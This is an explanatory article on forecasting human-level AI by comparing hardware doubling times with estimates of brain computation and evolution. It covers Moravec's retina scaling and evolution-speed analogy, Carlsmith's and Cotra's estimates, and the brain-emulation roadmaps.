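# Forecasting AI by comparing hardware growth with brains and evolution

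## Turning a hardware doubling time into a date

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to date the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence by comparing the growth of computing power with brains or evolution. Brains already do what the forecasters want machines to do, and evolution produced brains, so a forecaster can estimate how much computing a brain does, or how much evolution did, and use that amount as a target. Because computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades, the forecaster can then estimate when hardware will reach it. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil placed evolution and computing on one accelerating curve. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized model.

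Forecasts start from very different biological numbers, but nearly all use the same short calculation to turn them into a year.

### The crossing date

If a hardware trend stands at A today and doubles every T years, it will stand at A × 2^(t/T) after t years. Setting that equal to a requirement R and solving for t gives

years to wait = doubling time × log2(required ÷ available)

The base-2 logarithm of a growth factor is the number of doublings needed to reach it. A factor of 8 takes three doublings, and a factor of ten (an order of magnitude) takes about 3.3. The crossing date is the year in which the trend reaches the requirement.

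Suppose one person thinks a machine needs 10^13 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on real numbers per second) to do what a brain does, and another thinks it needs 10^17. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Hardware would reach the two estimates about 27 years apart if its speed doubles every two years, and about five and a half years apart if its speed doubles every five months.

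The wait depends on the logarithm of the hardware requirement, so an estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the wait by only ten doublings. An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait. With 20 doublings to go, a forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 18 months expects to wait 30 years, and one who assumes three years expects to wait 60. The available hardware also depends on spending, so a buyer willing to spend a thousand times more gains ten doublings at once. The calculation also assumes that the growth rate holds until the available hardware meets the requirement, which is a strong assumption when the wait is several decades.

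### A target and a speed

Forecasters in this tradition make two comparisons with biology, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The calculation above treats the brain's computing speed as a fixed target that improving hardware approaches. The total computation of evolution can serve as a much higher target.

The other comparison is between the speed of biological change and the speed of hardware growth. Suppose that brains in some line of animals took twenty million years to double in size, and computers take two years to double in power. Then computers are improving ten million times faster, the same figure Moravec gave for machines compared with evolution. To turn that ratio into a date, a forecaster has to say which animal today's machines match and assume that machines will pass through the remaining stages in roughly the same order and proportion as animals did. The crossing-date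 formula needs no such claims about how intelligence develops, only a requirement, a starting point and a growth rate.

### Four hardware series

"Computing power doubles every two years" can refer to at least four different trends, whose doubling times now range from about five months to about two years.

Strictly, Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore proposed that this number doubled every year, and in 1975 he revised that to every two years. Many people quote 18 months instead. Transistor counts are a poor guide to speed. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also switched faster, so clock speeds rose along with the counts. Then heat stopped clock speeds from rising much further, and designers used the extra transistors for parallel cores and specialised circuits instead. Performance per chip is closer to what forecasters want. Longterm Wiki's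 *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, which summarises a study of 47 AI chips released between 2010 and 2023, gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for this measure.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts its growth at 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The analysis divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. The 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A longer comparison gives nearly the same result. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times better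 per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

The largest machines grow faster than that because their owners also spend more on each one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI systems grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months, and that company-owned systems grew faster still. Comparing only the 2019 and 2025 leaders gives a slower rate, closer to a doubling a year. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had a little over 50 times the performance of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, the leader in 2019. Growth has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024. The record holder as of November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100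 chips. The seven-month pace may not last, because Meta plans a site with capacity equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would be a doubling time of ten or eleven months.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train one AI model, grows fastest. For the leading language models, it has risen about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold), so it has doubled every 5.2 months.

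| Series | What doubles | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | about 2 years | Moore's 1975 version |
| Price-performance | AI-chip speed per dollar | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Largest machines | Speed of the leading AI supercomputer | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| Largest machines | Capacity of the record data centre | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Training compute | Operations in a leading training run | 5.2 months | since 2020 |

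Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives 5.2, almost exactly the yearly growth in training compute. Counted in doublings, nearly four-fifths of that growth comes from bigger budgets and the rest from better chips. Extrapolating the five-month doubling time therefore mostly means assuming that developers will keep increasing their spending. If budgets levelled off, growth in training compute would slow towards the chips' doubling time of 1.7 years, apart from any gains from longer training runs.

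*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying a brain into software, surveyed hardware trends as they stood in the mid-2000s. It estimated that speed per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers, while the power of supercomputers grew tenfold every 3.9 years. These correspond to doubling times of 23, 13 and 14 months. Price-performance now doubles in about 20 months, a little faster than it did for commodity machines then and clearly slower than it did for supercomputers. Progress was slower in between. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on Cotra's report, she estimated around 2020 that computing costs had recently been halving every three to four years.

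The growth of the largest machines has sped up, from a doubling in size every 14 months to one every seven or nine. Growth in training compute has slowed after a very fast start. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, reproduces an OpenAI analysis that found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That is a rise of more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every 18 months would have produced a twelvefold rise over the same period. Growth in the total supply of AI computing has also slowed. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI puts its growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year.

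### Estimating what a brain computes

The other input to the formula is the computing power required. Neurons signal to each other by sending electrical spikes across junctions called synapses. The most common estimate for the brain multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that cross each one per second and the number of operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one spike. With 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the result is 10^15 FLOP/s.

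All three numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, collects about ten published estimates of this type. In 1989 Ralph Merkle took 10^15 synapses at ten spikes a second and got 10^16 operations a second. In 1996 Robert Freitas assumed a hundredth as many synapses, divided by the length of a computer word, and got about 10^12. In 1998 Nick Bostrom used a hundred spikes a second and got 10^17. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different synapse counts and firing rates, and Carlsmith thinks many of the firing rates are too high. He also points out that the estimates all assume a spike crossing a synapse is the right unit to count. If it isn't, they are all wrong, so their rough agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

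Recent estimates of the brain's computing speed still depend on the assumed firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a modelled human brain. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron per update, with every neuron updating as often as its recovery time permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. An average neuron fires perhaps once a second. A second calculation in the paper, based on storage capacity, gives 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, with a hundred-fold spread around it, as a unit for reporting large amounts of computing. It does not claim that a machine of that speed would reproduce a mind.

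A different approach starts from a program that already does the job of some part of the brain, and scales up. Moravec's estimate scales from 10^9 operations a second for the retina to 10^14 for the brain. The engineer Eric Drexler did the same in 2019 with neural networks for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that machines of 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, so an image classifier may not do the same work, and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than the synapse counts, though he takes the ones based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that the synapse counts are not far too low.

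Another approach is to estimate the computation needed to simulate the brain's physical parts at a chosen level of detail. The result depends almost entirely on that level. Henry Markram, who led a large brain-simulation project, estimated that a very detailed simulation would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and later that a real-time simulation of every molecule would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

Two further methods serve mainly as checks. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. AI Impacts compared the amount of traffic between the brain's parts with the traffic inside computers, and estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

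After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s was a plausible range for matching what the brain can do. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, and a cleverer design might need much less. Similarly, someone who had only a steel bridge to study might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build a brick one, without learning the smallest number that would do. The estimates also assume software that nobody may know how to write.

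The experts disagreed, partly over where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple neuron models that have had some success, and ask for evidence that more detail is needed. Others start from the brain's evident biochemical complexity, and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this. They have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

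Hardware has already passed Carlsmith's range, though. In 2020 he noted that a graphics chip with 10^14 FLOP/s sold for about $10,000, so his central figure of 10^15 cost around $100,000. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's average price for AI chips implied about $11,000 for the same speed at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs about 10^15 such operations a second, which puts Colossus 2 at roughly 1.5 × 10^21. That is over a million brains at Carlsmith's central figure and 15,000 at the top of his range. It is also slightly more than the level he thought unlikely to be necessary for even one brain. If human-level AI had needed only a brain's worth of FLOP/s, it would have arrived some time ago.

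### Emulation, level by level

Sandberg and Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered brain emulation, a stricter goal than matching a brain's abilities. An emulation copies a particular brain's internal workings, so the computing power it needs depends on how much biological detail it must copy. They listed the possible levels of detail and, for each one, multiplied the number of parts by the operations per part and the time-steps per second. They then applied the crossing-date formula with a budget of $1 million.

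| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year, commodity trend | Year, supercomputer trend | Year for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | already met |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2019 |
| Metabolites | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2029 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 2034 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 | 2038 |
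| Distribution of complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2043 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2069 |

In an informal poll at the workshop behind the whole brain emulation roadmap, the consensus was that emulation needs a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks and metabolites, a range of seven orders of magnitude in computing power. For a billion-dollar "Manhattan project", Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 19.1 years from the projected date on the commodity trend and 11.1 on the supercomputer trend. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the electrophysiological level is enough, meaning a model that divides each neuron into compartments and tracks the electrical state of each.

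The table gives 10^18 for the spiking row, but Carlsmith noticed that 10^15 synapses, ten operations each and a thousand steps a second make 10^19. Correcting this would move the dates by about six years on the slower trend and four on the faster, so a factor of ten again makes little difference here.

The choice of trend matters far more, because the two columns of dates for the same row are 15 to 90 years apart. Current chip prices give some idea of which trend was more accurate. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought AI chips with a peak speed of about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The spiking level requires 11 times that speed, or 3.5 more doublings, so at 1.7 years per doubling $1 million would buy enough in about 2032. The same calculation gives the mid-2050s for electrophysiology. Both dates fall between those in the two columns, a little nearer the middle than either end. They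 err on the early side, since they ignore everything in a computer except the chips, assume peak speed and use lower numerical precision than brain simulations often do.

The dates are quite different for a buyer with no budget limit. Colossus 2 has over a thousand times the computing power required for the spiking model and about a seventh of that required for the electrophysiological model. The largest data centre could reach the electrophysiological requirement in two or three years.

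Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) replaced the table's fixed assumptions with random draws. Each run of this Future of Humanity Institute model draws a level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a course for scanning technology and neuroscience. Across many runs, the model gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. Computing power was often not the limiting factor.

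*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the newest survey of the field, updates the 2008 roadmap. It reports that simulations of simplified neurons on large clusters have approached the scale of a human brain. For brains of mammalian size, it lists memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. The table in the 2008 roadmap instead projected enough memory years before enough processing speed at almost every level.

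Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs, and so which row of the table applies. Mapping the wiring has become much cheaper, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But at $100 each, mapping the some 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, without allowing for mammalian neurons being larger and harder to trace. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, written about the 2025 survey, puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", and a crossing date for FLOP/s is little help in predicting when it will happen.

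### Running and training

Everything so far concerns the speed a machine needs to run a brain-sized system. An emulation would get its software by copying an existing brain, but machine learning gets it by training, in which a model repeatedly attempts a task and the training process adjusts it after each attempt. Training is a separate and far larger requirement, measured as an amount of work in FLOP rather than a speed in FLOP/s.

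Training a model can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played nearly five million games against itself in training. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which would have taken tens to hundreds of years to train on the kind of medium-sized computer that can run it.

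The gap between the computation needed to run a system and to train it becomes very large at the size of a brain. In Cotra's report, a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s takes at least 10^30 FLOP to train with 2020 methods, and a thousand or a million times more if it takes hours or years to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer was fast enough in 2020 to run such a model, but training it there would have taken about 300,000 years, even at the low figure of 10^30 FLOP. Colossus 2 would need about 21 years at its peak speed, which no real training run sustains.

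Moravec and Kurzweil compared hardware with the running requirement, and the standard objection was that a fast computer does nothing without the right program. Both men knew this and argued separately that the software would come. Using the training requirement instead answers part of the objection, because training is how machine learning produces software that nobody knows how to write by hand. A forecast that includes training therefore gives a rough estimate of how hard the software is to produce. That estimate depends on the assumption that this much training would produce the abilities in question.

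To do 10^30 FLOP of training in a hundred days, a developer needs a machine of about 10^23 FLOP/s. Because of the gap, that machine could afterwards run some ten million copies of the finished model. On this picture, developers could run many copies of the first human-level AI at once, rather than a single system that barely fits on the world's largest computer.

The training requirement also makes it hard to avoid choosing between hardware series. In a summary that predates Colossus 2, Epoch AI named Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's low figure is 2,000 times that, or 11 doublings. If training compute keeps doubling every 5.2 months, it would reach that figure a little under five years after Grok 4. If budgets stop growing and only price-performance improves, it would take nearly 19 years. Better algorithms would shorten both times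 by reducing the training needed for a given ability.

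## Hans Moravec: the retina as a yardstick, and evolution at ten million times the speed

Hans Moravec built robots that steered by camera, first at Stanford in the 1970s and then at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1976) complained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the Stanford robot's program needed several minutes to process each image, and he concluded that the computers in AI laboratories were around a million times too slow to do what brains do. Few of his colleagues agreed. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing machines were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec spent the next three decades estimating how much faster computers needed to be and when they would reach that speed.

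### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started his best-known estimate from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than most of the brain, and programs for robot vision do a similar job. The retina sends its results down the optic nerve along about a million fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. It does this about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes

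1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of its tissue computes as densely, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure from 2020 and well inside his range.

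Moravec based his estimate on what nerve tissue achieves, regardless of how it does so. A rate of 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, is only 1,000 per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed instead that very efficient programs would reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. A commenter, Paul Hughes, objected that structures inside each neuron might raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that whatever those structures contribute in the retina already shows up in its output, unless the retina does something nobody suspects.

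The scaling step is much less reliable. The 1998 essay describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would fit into the brain at least 30,000 times. The dimensions in Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) give a ratio of 40,000 to 50,000. These discrepancies amount to one or two doublings. Using neuron counts instead of volume makes a bigger difference. The essay gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower the requirement a hundredfold, or by 6.6 doublings, to 10^12.

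One of Moravec's two checks used memory. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which at that ratio exactly matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the match is weak support, because he chose one byte as a round number and attributed the constant ratio in computers to what customers find convenient.

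Moravec also checked his estimate for the brain against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one-third or one-thousandth would have sounded about as plausible. A cleverer program that searched fewer positions would also have lowered the figure for the machine without changing anything about Kasparov.

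Another of his examples is evidence against using brain size to estimate how much computing power an ability needs. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, half the power Moravec assigned to a housefly. He explained such cases by picturing human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In his picture, the abilities on the peaks, which evolution has had longest to improve, need the full 100 million MIPS.

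### Ten million times faster

Moravec wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that computers' capacity to handle information had been growing about ten million times faster than nervous systems grew during human evolution.

The same ratio underlies a forecast Moravec made twenty years earlier. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) puts 300 million years between the first neurons and worms, about the same between worms and simple vertebrates, and another 300 million between simple vertebrates and humans. It has technology reaching electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. Each 30 years of engineering seemed to match 300 million years of evolution, so Moravec expected "truly smart machines by 2010".

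The article from 2000 replaced these broad stages with numbers. It set the neurons in large nervous systems beside the bits of memory in large computers:

| Animals | Neurons | Million years ago | Computer memory in bits | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals | a few hundred | 570 | a few hundred | 1940 |
| Primitive fish | 100,000 | 470 | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | a few million | 370 | millions | 1965 |
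| Small mammals | several hundred million | 220 | 100 million | 1985 |
| Early primates | several billion | under 65 | several billion | 1995 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 | tens of billions | 2000 |
| Humans | 100 billion | 0 | 100 billion | 2005 (forecast) |

Going from a few hundred to 100 billion takes about 28 doublings. Animals needed 570 million years for them, or 20 million years per doubling, and computers needed 65 years, or 2.3 years per doubling. The ratio is about nine million, which Moravec rounded to ten. (The economist Robin Hanson later used a slower doubling time for animal brains, 34 million years.)

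The result depends on which animals are in the table. Moravec said he was following the biggest nervous systems, but he also noted that dinosaurs had brains of several billion neurons when the first small mammals had a few hundred million. Early primates, after the dinosaurs died out, also had several billion. The size of the largest brain therefore barely changed for some 150 million years. The table shows steady growth because it follows the ancestors of humans, whose brains did keep growing.

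The table by itself also does not give a date for human-level AI. Moravec pointed out that his pairing of one neuron with one bit is arbitrary, and that another pairing would leave the slope unchanged. But it would change the year in which computers match humans. With one byte per synapse, as in his memory check, a human brain holds about 8,000 times as many bits as the computer in the last row.

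He got his dates by combining the speed comparison with the retina estimate. In his plan, robots would repeat 400 million years of vertebrate evolution in four decades, again a ratio of ten million. The first generation of general-purpose robots would have 5,000 MIPS and the intelligence of a lizard. Later generations would match a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, a monkey at 5 million and a human at 100 million. His magazine article *Rise of the Robots* put the lizard stage at 2010 and human-level robots at 2040. That schedule allows 30 years for a 20,000-fold increase in computing power, or just over two years per doubling, although he believed power was then doubling every year. He had allowed time for people to build and sell each generation.

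In this plan, Moravec assumed that a path of small, useful steps leads from simple robots to intelligent ones. Evolution can't plan ahead, so every enlargement of the brain had to benefit the animal overall. Since blind trial and error found such a path, Moravec argued, engineers can find one too, and they can also study how animals solve each problem. He was also encouraged by octopuses and birds, whose intelligence evolved separately from that of mammals. He thought that evolution had tested changes at a roughly steady rate while brains grew exponentially, so a steady engineering effort should be able to support exponential growth in robots.

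For a robot, however, a step is useful only if somebody will pay for it. An animal that finds slightly more food than its rivals leaves more offspring, but a robot that gets lost slightly less often than a useless one may not sell. Moravec knew this from experience. In 2000 only about ten thousand commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and their makers were struggling or had gone out of business. Customers returned machines that ran perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs, because they wanted six months between mistakes.

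Even if a path of small steps exists, AI developers needn't follow it. The argument includes no reason why machines must acquire a lizard's abilities before a mathematician's.

### Thirty years of changing dates

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced how his own forecasts had changed. Together with the earlier essays and the 1988 book, his account gives this sequence:

| Forecast made | Operations per second required | Machine | Expected |
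|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| 1976–78 | 10^12 | linked processors costing $1 million | late 1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | a $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | a $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | a $1,000 personal computer | the 2020s |

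Moravec made his first estimate by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. He hoped for a national effort like the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected one, and by the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would give AI researchers even a supercomputer. From then on he mostly estimated when cheap machines would arrive, which moved his forecast by decades.

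Moravec also raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. For the 1988 book he scaled up from the retina by neuron count. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because most neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. His predicted date for a $1,000 machine with that power hardly changed, because computing costs had begun to fall faster. By his figures, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every year in the late 1990s.

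In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that if the hardware trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the second part as a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030.) Later critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, cite him as having predicted human-level AI for 2010, but that date was for the supercomputer. Moravec also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and readers disagree over whether he was referring to computing power or to minds. He put robot colleagues that reason far better than people, and move and perceive about as well, half a century away, around 2038.

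Quoting only 2010 therefore treats the date for an expensive computer as a date for AI. It is fairer to criticize the 1978 essay, in which Moravec did promise truly smart machines by then. McCarthy, who refereed the *Mind Children* manuscript, did not dispute the hardware trend. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he calls the extrapolations "rather dull, though not inaccurate" but asks for more frankness about wishful thinking.

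### The 1998 commentary

The journal that published the 1998 essay also printed comments on it with Moravec's replies. In the sharpest comment, published in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the claim that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware, asking whose hardware Moravec meant. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the most powerful computer that any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show how that maximum had changed between 1960 and 1990, but he had mostly described typical machines.

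Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer. Giving 1% of AI laboratories the equipment of the other 99% would have multiplied their computing power by a hundred, he said, worth about seven years of progress, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the surviving laboratories would still have been better off. Moravec then granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and built a small model to illustrate his point.

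In the model a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a fully supported workstation. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, so it closes in about 20 years. Dismissing researchers lets the others have bigger computers:

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware ready in year |
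|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

These figures assume that only the computing budget is divided among the remaining researchers. Spending the saved salaries on computers too would bring the dates forward by up to another year. Even so, dismissing 99% of the researchers would gain only six or seven years, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget. Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years. He wrote that technology had been repeating the evolution of nervous systems at ten million times the speed because hundreds of thousands of workers had contributed, and that many of their advances depended on luck.

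This is a large concession, because if the speed-up needs a large workforce, faster chips alone don't determine the pace of progress. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He added that without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

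Moravec argued that evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", failures included, so engineers should manage with a feasible number too. Spread over 570 million years, 10^18 lives come to fewer than two billion a year. That might be enough for the single line of species leading to humans, but it is far too low for all animals, since far more insects than that are alive at any moment.

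Hanson's other objection was about knowledge. Moravec took his examples from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where more computing power helps. Many researchers had avoided those fields for that reason and worked on problems where they believed programs failed for lack of knowledge. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious, and needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would speed up along with hardware. Later events partly support both men. Language models acquire a great deal of knowledge by training on text, so computing power did help programs gain knowledge, but only because people had already written the text and put it online.

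Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the brain-emulation roadmap, doubted that the retina was a good yardstick. The retina is a flat, highly specialised structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Sandberg also preferred to compare neuron counts. He calculated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But this ratio is smaller than Moravec's, so using it would lower the estimate. A separate calculation, based on spikes travelling between small columns of cortical cells, gave him 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

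Moravec defended using volume for the comparison by arguing that two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice their size, so evolution should get as much computation as it can from each unit of volume. He admitted that the retina could mislead in either direction. It has to be thin and transparent, which may have forced evolution to pack it unusually tightly, or may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

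Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, was surprised that the essay put so much weight on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and little had come of it. Duch said speed was necessary, but so was the right structure, including ways to represent complex knowledge, common sense, time and space. Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is a thousand times smaller than a human's, and the computers of early AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that size is necessary, which Duch had not denied, but it doesn't show that size is enough. By Moravec's own 1978 figures, elephants have brains about five times as large as ours, which suggests that intelligence takes more than size.

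### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. In 1978 he expected a $10 million computer with the power of a million laboratory machines, or about 10^12 operations a second, by the start of the new century. Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars had reached a few times that speed by 1998, but by then he thought matching the brain would take a hundred times more computing power than he had forecast. In 1988 he had estimated the brain's power at 10^13 operations a second and predicted that a $10 million computer would match it before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that speed by 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers costing about $6 million.

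Moravec predicted that a $1,000 machine would perform 10^14 operations a second in the 2020s, and this came true if arithmetic on graphics-type chips counts. At Epoch AI's average price for AI chips at the end of 2025, that speed cost about $1,100 at 16-bit precision. Gaming graphics cards cost less per operation, so a buyer could probably have got that speed for $1,000 a few years earlier. However, Moravec measured computers by how fast they ran ordinary programs, and by that standard the main processor in a home computer still falls far short.

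One of the 1998 commenters, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, questioned this assumption. He suggested that reprogrammable chips attached to a desktop computer could match Deep Blue for less than $6,000. Moravec agreed that special hardware is sometimes worthwhile. He thought its advantage might be brief because general-purpose processors kept taking over its work, but in AI the advantage has lasted.

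Moravec estimated that personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak. Closing that gap by the end of 2025 took 20 doublings in about 26 years, or one every 16 months, and the move to low-precision arithmetic makes even that pace look faster than it was. In 1998 he had seen hints that the doubling time would fall below a year. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* still extrapolates an accelerating curve, on which computing becomes roughly a thousand times cheaper between 2023 and 2030, compared with ten times on a plain exponential. Epoch AI's 1.7-year doubling time would give about 17 times over the same period, much closer to the plain exponential.

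His forecasts for robots were too optimistic. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade to make reptile-like machines possible. Computers in his field did improve that much, from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 1,000 in 2000. But in 2000 he compared the resulting robots to guppies, and he had postponed the lizard stage to 2010. Computers with the 5,000 MIPS he specified were cheap well before 2010, but no robot appeared that could do almost any simple chore.

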